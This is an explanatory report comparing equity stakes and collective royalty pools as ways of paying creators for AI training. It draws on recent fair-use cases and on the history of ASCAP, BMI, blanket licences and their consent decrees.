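# Equity stakes and collective licensing as ways of paying creators for AI

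## Two ways to give creators a share of AI's gains

Generative AI models produce text, images, music and video after training on very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. AI developers, the companies that train or run these models, have often used that work without asking or paying the songwriters, performers, authors, photographers and others who created it. Two proposals would give these creators a lasting share of the money that AI brings in. One would make them part-owners of AI companies. The other would have developers pay royalties into a common pool, which an organization acting for many creators would divide among them. Both have precedents in the music business, where American songwriters have pooled their rights for more than a century and the big record companies took shares in Spotify.

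### What creators supply

Most of what creators supply is training material. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next small unit of a text, picture or recording, and software adjusts the model's internal settings after each error. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a legislative staff paper from California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, says that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly learned from roughly 10 trillion words. A novel of 100,000 words would be one 100-millionth of that, so a developer can nearly always do without any one book.

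Creators and publishers also supply material that a chatbot looks up when somebody asks a question. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches current web pages, often news articles, and composes an answer from them. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, an opinion written for the EU's highest court, records press publishers' complaints that chatbot companies take their articles without permission or payment, and that the answers may replace the articles and so reduce publishers' revenue. Because retrieval happens with every question, a developer could count the uses and pay for each one, whereas uses in training can't be counted so simply.

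Performers can also offer a recognisable name or voice. Copyright protects songs and recordings, but not the voice itself. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that Isbell, a songwriter, and several other musicians have brought a proposed class action accusing Suno, a company whose software generates songs, of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes. A licence that covers only recordings might not rule out such a claim.

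A single payment is a poor fit for AI training. A developer can sell access to a finished model for years, and the staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee saw no practical way to remove a given work from a trained model. A creator who later regrets the price therefore cannot withdraw the work and ask for more. Their paper cites a forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, that AI output could take up to 21% of film and television creators' revenue by 2028. CISAC's members have an interest in the matter, and the figure is a 2024 projection, but it shows why a fair one-off price would have to cover income that the creator may lose years after signing.

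Neil Turkewitz, a copyright commentator, has suggested that a training licence might be "a single transaction that exhausts the entire value of the underlying work". Kaufman (2025) cites the remark in *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing* to support licensing by consent; Kaufman works for Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences. But developers keep training new models, and a contract can require a new fee for each. A flat fee also pays the creator upfront, whatever happens to the company.

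### Shares, pools and the people behind the rights

An equity stake is part ownership of a company. Its value rises and falls with the company's, and its owner receives cash only from dividends or a sale. When the company issues new shares, each existing owner's percentage shrinks, which investors call dilution. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Its holder profits if the shares rise above that price and can let the warrant lapse if they don't.

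A royalty pool is the money a licence brings in before anyone divides it. The licence is often a blanket licence, which lets the buyer use every work in a catalogue for one fee. A collecting society sells these licences on behalf of many rightsholders, so a developer doesn't have to sign a separate contract with each one. The society collects the fees and pays them out under a distribution rule, the formula that sets each rightsholder's share.

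A rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright, often a record label or publisher that acquired it from the creator. Licence money usually reaches the rightsholder first, and the creator's share depends on an older contract that may not mention AI. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (June 2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, had sued two of the three largest record companies over the proceeds of AI settlements.

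A 2022 Belgian law tries to protect creators from this problem in online streaming and content sharing. Authors and performers who have signed away their exclusive rights keep a right to payment that they cannot waive, and collecting societies claim the money directly from the online services. The law's opponents include subsidiaries of Google, Spotify and Meta, but also of Sony, Universal and Warner, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). Szpunar advised in November 2026 that EU law does not in principle rule out separating the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, but that some of Belgium's detailed rules go too far.

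### A worked example

A hypothetical AI developer has annual revenue of $1 billion and 1 billion shares priced at $10 each, giving it a market value of $10 billion. It offers one million creators, as a group, a choice between a single payment of $200 million, 5% of its revenue for ten years, and 2% of its shares. Those 20 million shares are worth $200 million at the time of the offer.

The company then meets one of three fates:

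- It fails. Revenue stays at $1 billion for two years, then the company closes and its shares are worthless.
- It grows slowly. Revenue climbs in equal steps to $1.5 billion in the tenth year, for a total of $12.5 billion, and the company ends up worth $15 billion.
- It grows tenfold. Revenue climbs in equal steps to $10 billion in the tenth year, for a total of $55 billion, and the company ends up worth $100 billion.

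| Outcome | Flat fee | 5% of revenue | 2% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fails | $200 million ($200 per creator) | $100 million ($100) | $0 |
| Slow growth | $200 million ($200) | $625 million ($625) | $300 million ($300) |
| Tenfold growth | $200 million ($200) | $2.75 billion ($2,750) | $2 billion ($2,000) |

The flat fee pays more only if the company fails. But even the highest figure in the table is only $2,750 per creator over ten years, or $275 a year, from a company that has become worth $100 billion. Dividing the money equally is also a simplification. Most distribution rules pay more for works that are used more, and a rightsholder may take a share first. If a publisher passed on a quarter of the $2,750, the author would get about $690.

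Royalties give creators more than shares do in both growth cases here, but that result depends on the numbers assumed. If investors had valued the company at twenty times its yearly revenue instead of ten, the shares would have been worth $4 billion after tenfold growth. Unlike royalties, which depend on sales, share prices depend on the later profits investors expect.

Dilution would reduce the creators' gains. If the company doubled its share count to 2 billion on the way to $100 billion, the creators' 20 million shares would be 1% of the company, worth $1,000 per creator. Without other dilution, a warrant to buy 20 million shares at $10 each would gain about $1.8 billion under tenfold growth and about $100 million under slow growth. It would be worth nothing if the company failed, though the creators would have risked no cash.

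### What each side gets if talks fail

No developer would offer 5% of its revenue for works it could safely use for free. In economics, a party's outside option, or fallback position, is what it gets if negotiations fail. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, a party is in a strong position when it can walk away without losing much and the other side cannot.

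A catalogue of songs might add $500 million to the developer's profits. If the law requires permission to train on the songs, the developer would lose that gain if talks failed, so it would pay up to $500 million for a licence. If the law lets it train on them for free, it would pay only for extras such as clean files and early access, which might be worth $50 million. If the law is unclear, the most it would pay is somewhere in between. For example, a 30% risk of a $1 billion court judgment costs $300 million on average, so even a developer that expects to win might still pay $250 million for a licence.

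The basic argument for pooling rights is that a developer loses almost nothing when one songwriter refuses a deal, but loses the catalogue when a million refuse together. This applies whether the group wants royalties or shares. But joint refusal can break antitrust law, so the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) suggests that Congress consider letting rightsholders bargain collectively without antitrust liability.

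### Whether training needs permission

In the United States the question was still open in December 2026. Copying a protected work normally requires a licence, but the Copyright Act makes an exception for "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

Two federal trial judges in California ruled for developers on training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the approval to July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but on a record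 with no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Better evidence could therefore produce a different result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* makes the same point about both decisions. It also reports that the US Copyright Office said in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not.

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling to address whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had trained its search tool on some 25,000 memos, whose writers drew on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in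 *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use because Ross aspired to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

The opinion also notes that Ross's tool was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect other courts to test the opinion's reasoning soon. That reasoning looks more dangerous for a company that trains on songs to sell songs than for one whose general chatbot was trained on some novels.

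Several larger cases are pending. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling in their litigation against OpenAI, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). OpenAI could cite 20 briefs in favour of fair use, including the US government's. Fair use was also undecided in the record labels' first case against Suno at the end of October, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing.

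Licences have become evidence in these disputes. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in its brief against OpenAI that there is a robust market for training licences, and that courts should therefore count harm to that market against fair use. On this argument, every licence a developer signs makes it harder to claim that no licence was necessary. The argument is somewhat circular, because a developer may buy a licence only to avoid being sued.

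European law has a written exception for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. On November 3, 2026, Szpunar advised the Court of Justice that the exception generally covers the training of language models. The case, brought against Google by the Hungarian web publisher Like Company, is the court's first on generative AI. The advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, and Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, observes that the court often follows such advice, and that the exception would not cover training on plainly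 illegal sources such as pirate sites. National courts may be stricter. Green (2026), in *Humans 1, AI 0*, reports that GEMA, the German collecting society for music, has already won a case against Suno.

Szpunar was less favourable to developers on retrieval. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the outcome would depend on whether the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, and whether its answer reused the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original. Anyone may still repeat bare facts. If the judges agree, European publishers will have more to sell for retrieval than for training, at least where they have not opted out.

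Szpunar believes this leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel disagrees, because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may vanish from the search results that bring in most of its readers, while Google can turn to another publisher. That seems right for one publisher facing Google, but the argument is weaker when the chatbot company has no search engine or when many publishers refuse together.

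### Three questions for every case

Any such arrangement can be judged on three things besides how much money reached creators. One is its effect on incentives. A creator who receives a royalty gains when the AI product sells more, even if some of those sales replace the creator's own. A shareholder wants the company's value to rise and may accept a low royalty to help raise it. This creates a conflict of interest if a label owns the shares and its artists live on the royalties. An extra $275 a year would do little to encourage new work, such as novels.

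Another measure of either scheme is how it changed market concentration among AI developers and among rightsholders. A large developer can afford a blanket licence, or give up 2% of its shares, more easily than a start-up can. A licensing pool that controls nearly every song may charge more than competing sellers would.

Finally, the two approaches leave creators with different bargaining power in the next round of talks. A collecting society whose licence expires after three years can threaten to withhold its catalogue again. Creators who grant a permanent licence in return for 2% of the shares give up that option, and with 2% of the votes they will have little say in how the company is run.

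## ASCAP and BMI: how songwriters gained power by pooling their rights

Since 1897, American law has given the owner of a song's copyright the exclusive right to perform it in public for profit. But so many businesses played music, and most performances were so brief, that individual owners could neither negotiate with every business nor catch those that didn't pay, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *BMI v. CBS* (1979). In 1914 the composer Victor Herbert and a handful of colleagues founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to license their songs together. The French collecting society had opened an American branch three years earlier but attracted little interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025).

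Restaurants and hotels argued that they didn't have to pay ASCAP because they charged for food, not music. Shanley's, a restaurant on Broadway, had professional singers perform the title song of Herbert's comic opera *Sweethearts* on a stage, with an orchestra. Herbert sued, and two lower courts sided with the restaurant because it didn't charge admission. The restaurant's lawyers also suggested that the song might have driven away more diners than it attracted. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herbert v. Shanley Co* (1917), Justice Holmes wrote, "If music did not pay it would be given up." He rejected the argument that the music was free, since diners paid for the whole evening.

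Before the 1917 ruling, a restaurant that failed to reach a deal with ASCAP could go on playing its members' songs for nothing. Afterwards it had to buy a licence, stop playing those songs or risk a lawsuit. AI developers who fail to reach a deal with creators can still train on their work without paying, at least where courts accept that training is fair use.

### Radio and the boycott of 1941

Radio stations needed music all day and were much easier to find than dance bands. ASCAP charged them 3% of their advertising income in the early 1930s and 5% from 1935, according to WorldHistory.us. History of Rock's *American Society Composers and Publishers (ASCAP)* puts ASCAP's radio income at $750,000 in 1932 and $4.3 million in 1939. Both sources are popular histories and their figures may be rough, but they suggest radio payments rose more than fivefold during the Depression.

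In 1934 the Justice Department sued to dissolve ASCAP, charging that its pool of copyrights let it dominate radio broadcasting. After two weeks of trial the government obtained a postponement and then stopped pursuing the case, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Columbia Broadcasting System v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (1977).

ASCAP then asked for a large increase, though accounts differ on the new rate. WorldHistory.us gives it as 7.5%, History of Rock as 10%, and the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* as 15%. The broadcasters had prepared for a fight by organizing their own collecting society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939, with the CBS network among the leaders. BMI opened for business in April 1940. When the two sides failed to agree, ASCAP's songs went off the air on January 1, 1941.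 They stayed off until October 29, according to *1941 ASCAP Boycott* (2015), an article on a radio hobbyists' website. During the boycott, stations played BMI's songs and music whose copyright had expired.

ASCAP fared worse. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* reports that it settled with NBC for 2.75% of net sales of airtime on network programmes and 2.25% on local ones. These rates were roughly half the old 5%, though the old rate applied to advertising revenue, so the bases may not match exactly. If 5% had brought in $4.3 million, the same sales would have yielded between $1.9 million and $2.4 million at the new rates. ASCAP also went ten months without fees from the stations that joined the boycott. During the boycott, it settled a new federal antitrust suit by accepting a consent decree that required it to offer an alternative to the annual blanket licence.

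The broadcasters saved less than those percentages imply, because they now had to pay BMI as well. By the 1970s almost every radio and television station held a blanket licence from both societies. The fee dispute had left stations paying a second pool rather than buying songs one by one.

Songwriters whom ASCAP had neglected benefited most clearly. According to Priceonomics, a data journalism site, BMI signed up writers of blues, country and folk music, which ASCAP had ignored in favour of music from New York and Los Angeles. The site also says that the Black musicians ASCAP did represent mostly played styles, such as jazz, that white audiences had already adopted. The University of Oregon's history also lists gospel and rhythm and blues among BMI's genres. The writers BMI signed gained a way to collect royalties and, during the boycott, a national audience. Radio World reports that listeners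 liked the music.

BMI's owners, however, were the companies that paid for the music, and CBS kept its stake until 1959. A songwriter who joined BMI was relying on a society whose shareholders would profit from low fees. A label with shares in an AI company has a similar conflict of interest, although in that case the seller owns part of the buyer.

ASCAP's 1941 dispute with broadcasters is a discouraging precedent for creators who hope to withhold their work from AI developers. ASCAP represented most popular songs, and its members withheld them together. But the broadcasters had spent more than a year building an alternative and could fill the remaining airtime with public domain music. AI developers can also use works that are out of copyright, and they have enough money to commission new ones.

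### What a blanket licence saves, and what it costs

If 10,000 publishers each had to sign a contract with each of 1,000 radio stations, they would need 10 million contracts. With a collecting society in the middle, 11,000 would be enough, one for each publisher and one for each station. Even a single large buyer needs far fewer licences this way. The trial judge in the CBS case found that the network would have needed between 4,000 and 8,000 separate licences a year to do without ASCAP.

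Policing also takes less work. Someone listening to a station for one composer's songs could note everyone else's with little extra effort. A station with a blanket licence cannot use more than it has paid for, so the society doesn't have to check for overuse, though it still needs some record of what was played to divide the money. Besen (2008), in *Regulating Intellectual (Property) Monopolies*, adds that the licence works as insurance. A nightclub owner may not know what the band will play next, and without a blanket licence could be liable for an unlicensed song.

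Under a blanket licence, a station pays nothing extra for one more play. The economist Cirace (1978) sets out an economic justification for this in *CBS v. ASCAP*. One person's listening doesn't prevent anyone else's, and playing an existing song again uses up no resources, so a charge for each play would discourage some plays without saving any resources.

But a blanket licence also makes songs cheap compared with everything else a station might broadcast, because playing one more song adds nothing to the fee. *Who Killed the Radio Star* (Katz and Sarid, 2021) argues that these licences pushed commercial stations towards recorded music and away from producing other programmes. On this view, the licences that helped songwriters took work from the other people who made radio. Katz and Sarid think historians have exaggerated television's part in the change, but the two causes are hard to separate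 because television was taking radio's audience in the same years.

The blanket licence also removes price competition between songs. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *BMI v. CBS*, pointed out that a network paid no more to play a current hit in prime time than to use an unknown tune in the background of a soap opera, so a new songwriter could not win business by charging less. The majority replied that ASCAP paid more for popular songs, so composers still competed to write music that people wanted to hear. This competition gives composers a reason to write good songs, but it doesn't limit the total fee.

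American cinemas show that licensing songs individually can work. After some 200 theatre owners won an antitrust case against ASCAP in 1948, film producers began to buy the right to perform a song in cinemas together with the right to put it on the soundtrack. A producer can usually replace a song that is too expensive, so the song's owner can charge no more than it is worth over the next best choice. Besen's example is "Happy Birthday to You", which was so expensive that films often used "For He's a Jolly Good Fellow" instead. Besen attributes the success of this market to the small number of songs in each film, the sums at stake and the time available to find the owners, advantages that a nightclub with a live band lacks.

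A society can also handle the paperwork while each owner sets a price. The Copyright Clearance Center tried this with photocopies of journal articles. Besen reports that users found the record-keeping cumbersome and preferred to pay a single sum. Downloads are easier to count than photocopies, so the same scheme might succeed today.

### When a pool raises prices and when it lowers them

A pool's effect on the price of music depends on whether its members' works can replace one another or have to be used together. To see the difference in a simple model, let P be the total price of the licences a buyer needs, where 1 is the most that any buyer would pay, and let Q be the share of potential buyers who buy at price P. Suppose demand is Q = 1 − P, so half of them buy at a price of 1/2 and all of them buy at zero. Suppose also that issuing a licence costs nothing.

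A single pool that charges a price P earns P(1 − P). It earns the most, 1/4, at P = 1/2. At a price of 0.4 or 0.6, it would earn 0.24.

Now suppose that n sellers each own a part that every buyer needs. Each sets its own price, p, and earns p(1 − P), where P is the sum of all their prices. If one seller adds a cent, it gains a cent from each of the 1 − P buyers who stay but loses p from each buyer who leaves. Each seller therefore gains by raising its price until p = 1 − P. Adding up the n prices gives P = n(1 − P), so P = n/(n + 1). Parisi and Depoorter call this kind of market a "complementary oligopoly" in *The Market for Intellectual Property*.

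Finally, suppose the catalogues are interchangeable and each buyer needs only one. A seller who charges 0.20 loses every customer to a rival who charges 0.19, and sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero.

| Sellers | Total price | Share of buyers who pay | Sellers' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Two, both essential | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
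| Four, all essential | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.16 |
| Nine, all essential | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.09 |
| Two or more, interchangeable | near 0 | nearly all | near 0 |

When every catalogue is essential, separate sellers together charge more than a pool would and still earn less, because each ignores the customers its price drives away from the others. A pool is therefore better for both creators and users. When catalogues are interchangeable, a pool raises the price from almost nothing to 1/2, and creators gain at users' expense.

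Real works are rarely perfect replacements for one another, so competition usually leaves the better ones some income. In Besen's patent example, the best technology saves a manufacturer $1 per unit compared with the second best and $5 compared with the third, so its owner can charge up to $1 per unit. If the owners of the best two merged, they could charge up to $5.

Songs can be substitutes or complements. The trial judge in the CBS suit found that songs fall into classes, and that one song in a class may serve a network as well as another. Songs in the same class are therefore substitutes when a producer is choosing music for a scene. But the Copyright Office notes that when a song's co-writers belong to different performing-rights organizations (PROs), a user may need a licence from each PRO to play it. Those licences are complements. Whole catalogues fall somewhere in between. A nightclub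 that takes requests needs all the big ones, whereas radio stations managed without ASCAP's for ten months in 1941.

Most AI training data is closer to the substitutes case, since a developer rarely needs any particular book. Besen defines the competitive price of a song as the difference between what a licensee would pay for the catalogue with and without that song. By that standard, a developer would pay almost nothing for most single books, even though it could not build a language model without text. A pool of authors would raise the price well above this level.

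Most commercial recordings are an exception because they involve two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. If the law requires permission for training, a company that trains a music generator on them needs it from both the publisher and the label. With two essential sellers, the pricing model gives a total price of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

The timing of a licence also matters. Besen observes that a film producer can swap one song for another before the film is finished, but a television station that airs the finished film has to pay for whatever is on the soundtrack. An AI developer that buys licences before training can likewise choose among works, but after training it cannot practically remove a work from the model. If a court then decides that the developer needed permission, every owner whose work it used has a claim, and it can no longer avoid a high price by choosing a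 different book.

The model also assumes many small buyers who take or leave the posted price. ASCAP and BMI faced only three television networks, and Cirace argued that with so few parties, economists could not predict the price. In the model, the price could be anything from zero to 1/2, depending on how the parties bargained. Cirace thought ASCAP had the stronger bargaining position, because performance rights made up less than 1% of the cost of an hour-long programme and a higher fee would hardly reduce the networks' use of music. Training licences could make up a much larger share of an AI developer's costs, so the developer would have a stronger reason to resist a higher fee.

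### Why the blanket licence survived in court

In 1969 CBS asked ASCAP and BMI for a licence that would charge it only for the music it used. It then sued both societies, although it had helped to found BMI. American courts treat price-fixing among competitors as illegal "per se", meaning they condemn it without studying its effects. CBS argued that the blanket licence was price-fixing because thousands of rival composers were selling their songs at one common price.

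After an eight-week trial, Judge Morris Lasker dismissed the case in 1975 because CBS could have bought the rights directly from composers and publishers. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision two years later. It accepted that some markets might need a common price to exist, and that radio might be one of them. But it reasoned that if CBS could deal directly with composers, as ASCAP had argued, network television didn't need the blanket licence, so this justification didn't apply.

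The Supreme Court overturned the appeal ruling in 1979 by eight votes to one. Justice White conceded that the composers had literally fixed a price, but noted that two business partners do the same when they agree on what to charge. The per se rule is for practices that almost always reduce competition, and the majority doubted that the blanket licence was one of them. The licence gave immediate access to millions of songs and protection against lawsuits, which no single composer could sell. White therefore treated it as partly a separate product, with the individual songs as raw material.

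The majority also relied on the safeguards around the licence. Members could still sell rights to their own songs, and CBS had not claimed that they colluded on those prices. A court supervised ASCAP under its consent decree. The Justice Department agreed with the two societies that the licence was not illegal per se, and Congress had used blanket licences in the Copyright Act of 1976.

The blanket licence could still be unlawful in some settings. The justices sent the case back for possible review under the "rule of reason", in which a court weighs a practice's benefits against its harm to competition. Justice Stevens agreed that the per se rule did not apply, but would have ruled against ASCAP and BMI without sending the case back, because they refused to license anything less than their whole catalogues. CBS lost in 1980, when the appeal judges found no evidence that it had tried to buy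 rights directly and failed. Besen considers this a mistake, because a network had little reason to pay composers directly unless its blanket fee fell by at least as much.

The decision gives an AI licensing pool some protection but not much certainty. A pool of 100,000 authors could claim the same savings from avoiding separate contracts that impressed the justices. Its members would find it harder to argue that developers need instant access to every work, because developers plan training in advance, as a producer plans a film. A pool of four large publishers, each able to negotiate for itself, would save very little and look more like an ordinary cartel. White also noted that new technology might weaken the case for blanket licences.

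### Whether music needs a single society

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Collecting societies may be natural monopolies because much of their cost is fixed. If monitoring the nation's radio stations costs $10 million a year, five societies that each do it will spend $50 million to collect the same royalties. The Supreme Court said in 1979 that it was inefficient for too many organizations to duplicate one another's monitoring.

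In *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property* (1989), a RAND study, Besen and Kirby gave qualified support to collective licensing. They concluded that joint pricing may be inevitable once owners administer their rights together, and that in many cases it can leave everyone better off than individual pricing. But they would confine it to uses that owners cannot police themselves. In a 1992 article with the economist Steven Salop, they added that several societies might compete if administrative costs were small.

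The legal scholar Ariel Katz (2005) went further in *The Potential Demise of Another Natural Monopoly*, questioning whether the management of performing rights had ever been a natural monopoly. In a second article with the same main title, Katz (2006) argued that digital technology was removing many of the costs that had served to justify the monopoly. Page, in *Critique of the Katz Papers*, wrote that the papers had influenced the European Commission's competition officials, but objected that the theory neglected how licensing works in practice. Page was then head of research at a British alliance of collecting societies, which had much to lose if Katz was right. Towse and Handke, in *Regulating Copyright Collecting Societies*, also doubted that technology would end the tendency towards monopoly. They pointed out that many societies act as trade unions and provide a form of social insurance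 for small creators, and that competition might put these roles at risk.

Streaming has since provided some support for Katz's argument. Streaming services log every play automatically. In *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, Priest (2021) reports that Spotify, Apple and Amazon controlled two-thirds of the world market. The major labels license their recordings directly to such services, and Priest describes these licences as by far the most lucrative in the music business. Shops, bars, radio stations and other users that are expensive to license one by one accounted for less than 15% of the PROs' revenue.

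The number of American PROs has also grown, which one would not expect in a natural monopoly. SESAC, founded in 1931, was the only lasting rival to ASCAP and BMI for decades, but three more have opened since 2013. According to the Copyright Office, PROs compete for songwriters through the royalties and services they offer. This competition benefits successful songwriters but does not necessarily lower prices for music users. A bar that needs a licence from every PRO cannot bargain with one by threatening to switch to another, so each new PRO may add to its bill, as in the model with essential sellers.

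AI training resembles streaming more than it resembles the restaurants of 1914, because few companies train large models and a major publisher can find and bill them without help. A photographer or novelist usually can't, because a lawyer's fee for one contract might exceed the payment. These creators most need a pool, but a developer would hardly notice if their work were missing. Most of a pool's bargaining power would come from the big rightsholders, who can do best on their own. Priest expects that losing the major publishers' streaming rights would badly weaken the PROs, and perhaps ruin them.

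## The ASCAP and BMI consent decrees: what regulation did to prices and competition

The Justice Department sued ASCAP and BMI in 1941 for unlawfully using market power that each had gained by pooling performance rights. It objected to the single price for competing songs but wanted to keep the immediate access that blanket licences provide. The Department of Justice (2016) describes the consent decrees that settled the two cases as an effort to keep the blanket licence while preventing the societies from abusing their power.

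The government sued BMI again in 1964, and they agreed on a new decree in 1966. BMI's latest decree dates from 1994 and ASCAP's from 2001. In *Statement of the Department of Justice*, Delrahim (2021), who then headed the department's antitrust division, put the two societies' combined share of the American market for performance rights at about 90%.

### What the decrees require

The main terms are similar for both societies:

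- Songwriters and publishers keep the right to license their own songs directly, because the society's rights are non-exclusive.
- The society must license its whole catalogue to any user who asks.
- It must offer similar terms to similar users. ASCAP's decree defines these as businesses in the same industry that use music in similar ways and about as often.
- It must offer some users an alternative to the ordinary blanket licence. Broadcasters, for instance, can choose to pay programme by programme.
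- If the society and a user can't agree on a fee, a federal court in New York sets one.

The decrees also protect songwriters from the societies, which must admit anyone who meets certain requirements and cannot bind a member for more than five years at a time.

Direct deals became more attractive in 2012, when an appeals court required ASCAP to offer a blanket licence whose fee falls as the user licenses songs elsewhere. BMI later offered Pandora, an internet radio service, a similar licence with a floor of 10% of the full fee and an administrative charge of 3% of the rest. Pandora would therefore owe BMI 12.7% of the full fee even if it licensed every BMI song directly.

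ASCAP has had a rate court since 1950, but BMI got one only in 1994, at its own request. BMI gave up the right to withhold its catalogue, but in return it could expect steady income during disputes and fewer of the antitrust suits that had regularly accompanied its fee negotiations. The government agreed to the change but warned that it did not want rates set by judges to replace competition.

### How a rate case works

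A user asks for a licence in writing, and the society names the fee it considers reasonable. If they don't agree on a fee within a set time, either can ask the court to set one. In the meantime, the user may play the songs it has applied for at an interim fee, which the court can correct later.

At trial the society has to prove that its fee is reasonable. If it can't, the judge sets a fee based on all the evidence. "Reasonable" means fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither had to make a deal. Judges usually look for a benchmark, which is a recent licence between similar parties for similar rights, and adjust it for differences. They also have to consider whether the market for that licence was competitive enough to trust its price.

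Good benchmarks for free-market prices are scarce because most users buy performance rights from the two regulated societies. Licences signed under the decrees are a doubtful guide to those prices because both sides knew they could go to court, while licences signed outside the decrees may reflect the seller's market power.

The procedure removes a society's power to refuse a licence. In 1941 ASCAP's songs went off the air for ten months when fee talks failed. Today a station that disliked ASCAP's price could apply for a licence and keep playing the songs. Suppose a catalogue is worth 10% of a station's revenue, but the station expects a judge to set a fee of 2% and a trial to cost it another 0.3%. The station will pay no more than 2.3% to settle.

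### Pandora and the publishers who tried to leave

Pandora plays songs chosen to suit each listener, who can skip a song but not request one. Its revenue rose from about $19 million in fiscal 2009 to more than $600 million in fiscal 2014. Judge Cote (2014), in *United States of America v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers*, found that over half of Pandora's revenue went to record companies for the recordings, and only about 4% to the PROs for the songs.

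This gap had a political origin. In 1995 Congress gave the owners of recordings a right to payment from digital services and banned the rate courts from considering those payments when they priced songs. Music publishers had lobbied for the ban because they feared that low fees for recordings would drag down the price of songs. Instead, a public board set fees for recordings at many times the price of songs, and the ban stopped publishers from using those fees as evidence. Congress partly repealed it in the Music Modernization Act of 2018.

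In 2010 the publisher EMI told ASCAP that it might leave altogether. To keep EMI, ASCAP changed its rules in April 2011 so that members could take back their rights for internet services while ASCAP continued to license their music to everyone else. EMI used the new rule within days, and Sony and Universal followed in 2013.

Many songwriters disliked the plan, and six songwriters on ASCAP's board abstained from the vote. After deducting overhead, ASCAP splits what it collects equally between writers and publishers. Writers worried that publishers would be less open about the money from direct licences and might keep some of it, such as advances. The publishers eventually hired ASCAP to distribute that money, which eased this concern.

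In September 2013 Cote ruled that the decree did not allow partial withdrawals. ASCAP must license its whole catalogue to anyone who asks, so a song that stays with ASCAP for radio stations is available to Pandora too. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld this reading in *Pandora Media, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2015). The judges noted that publishers could still refuse to license Pandora, but only by keeping their songs out of ASCAP entirely.

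Judge Louis Stanton, who ran BMI's rate court, reached a similar conclusion in December 2013, ruling that a publisher that withdrew a song from BMI's digital licences would lose BMI's services for that song everywhere, including radio stations and bars. By the end of March 2014 Sony, EMI, Universal and a fourth publisher, BMG, had all suspended their withdrawals from BMI. A big publisher can negotiate with a few streaming services, but it would need a large staff to collect from every bar. According to an ASCAP executive, the publishers couldn't keep track of the thousands of small internet services, so Sony had persuaded ASCAP to go on licensing those.

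### Why two judges set different rates

While the withdrawals lasted, Pandora signed direct licences with the publishers. These contracts used an "industry-wide" rate, the percentage of revenue that Pandora would pay if one publisher owned every song. Each publisher received a share of that amount based on how often Pandora played its music. ASCAP and BMI each had a little under half the market, so an industry-wide rate of 5% corresponds to roughly 2.3% for either society's catalogue. The table converts the direct licences in this way and compares them with the rates the two judges set.

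| Licence with Pandora | Period | Equivalent rate for one society's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| EMI, direct | 2012–2013 | 1.85% |
| Sony, direct | 2013 | 2.28% (ASCAP), 2.25% (BMI) |
| Universal, direct | July–December 2013 | 3.42% (ASCAP), 3.38% (BMI) |
| Universal, direct | 2014 | 3.83% (BMI) |
| Sony, direct | 2014 | 5.85% (BMI) |
| ASCAP, court-set | 2011–2015 | 1.85% |
| BMI, court-set | 2013–2016 | 2.5% |

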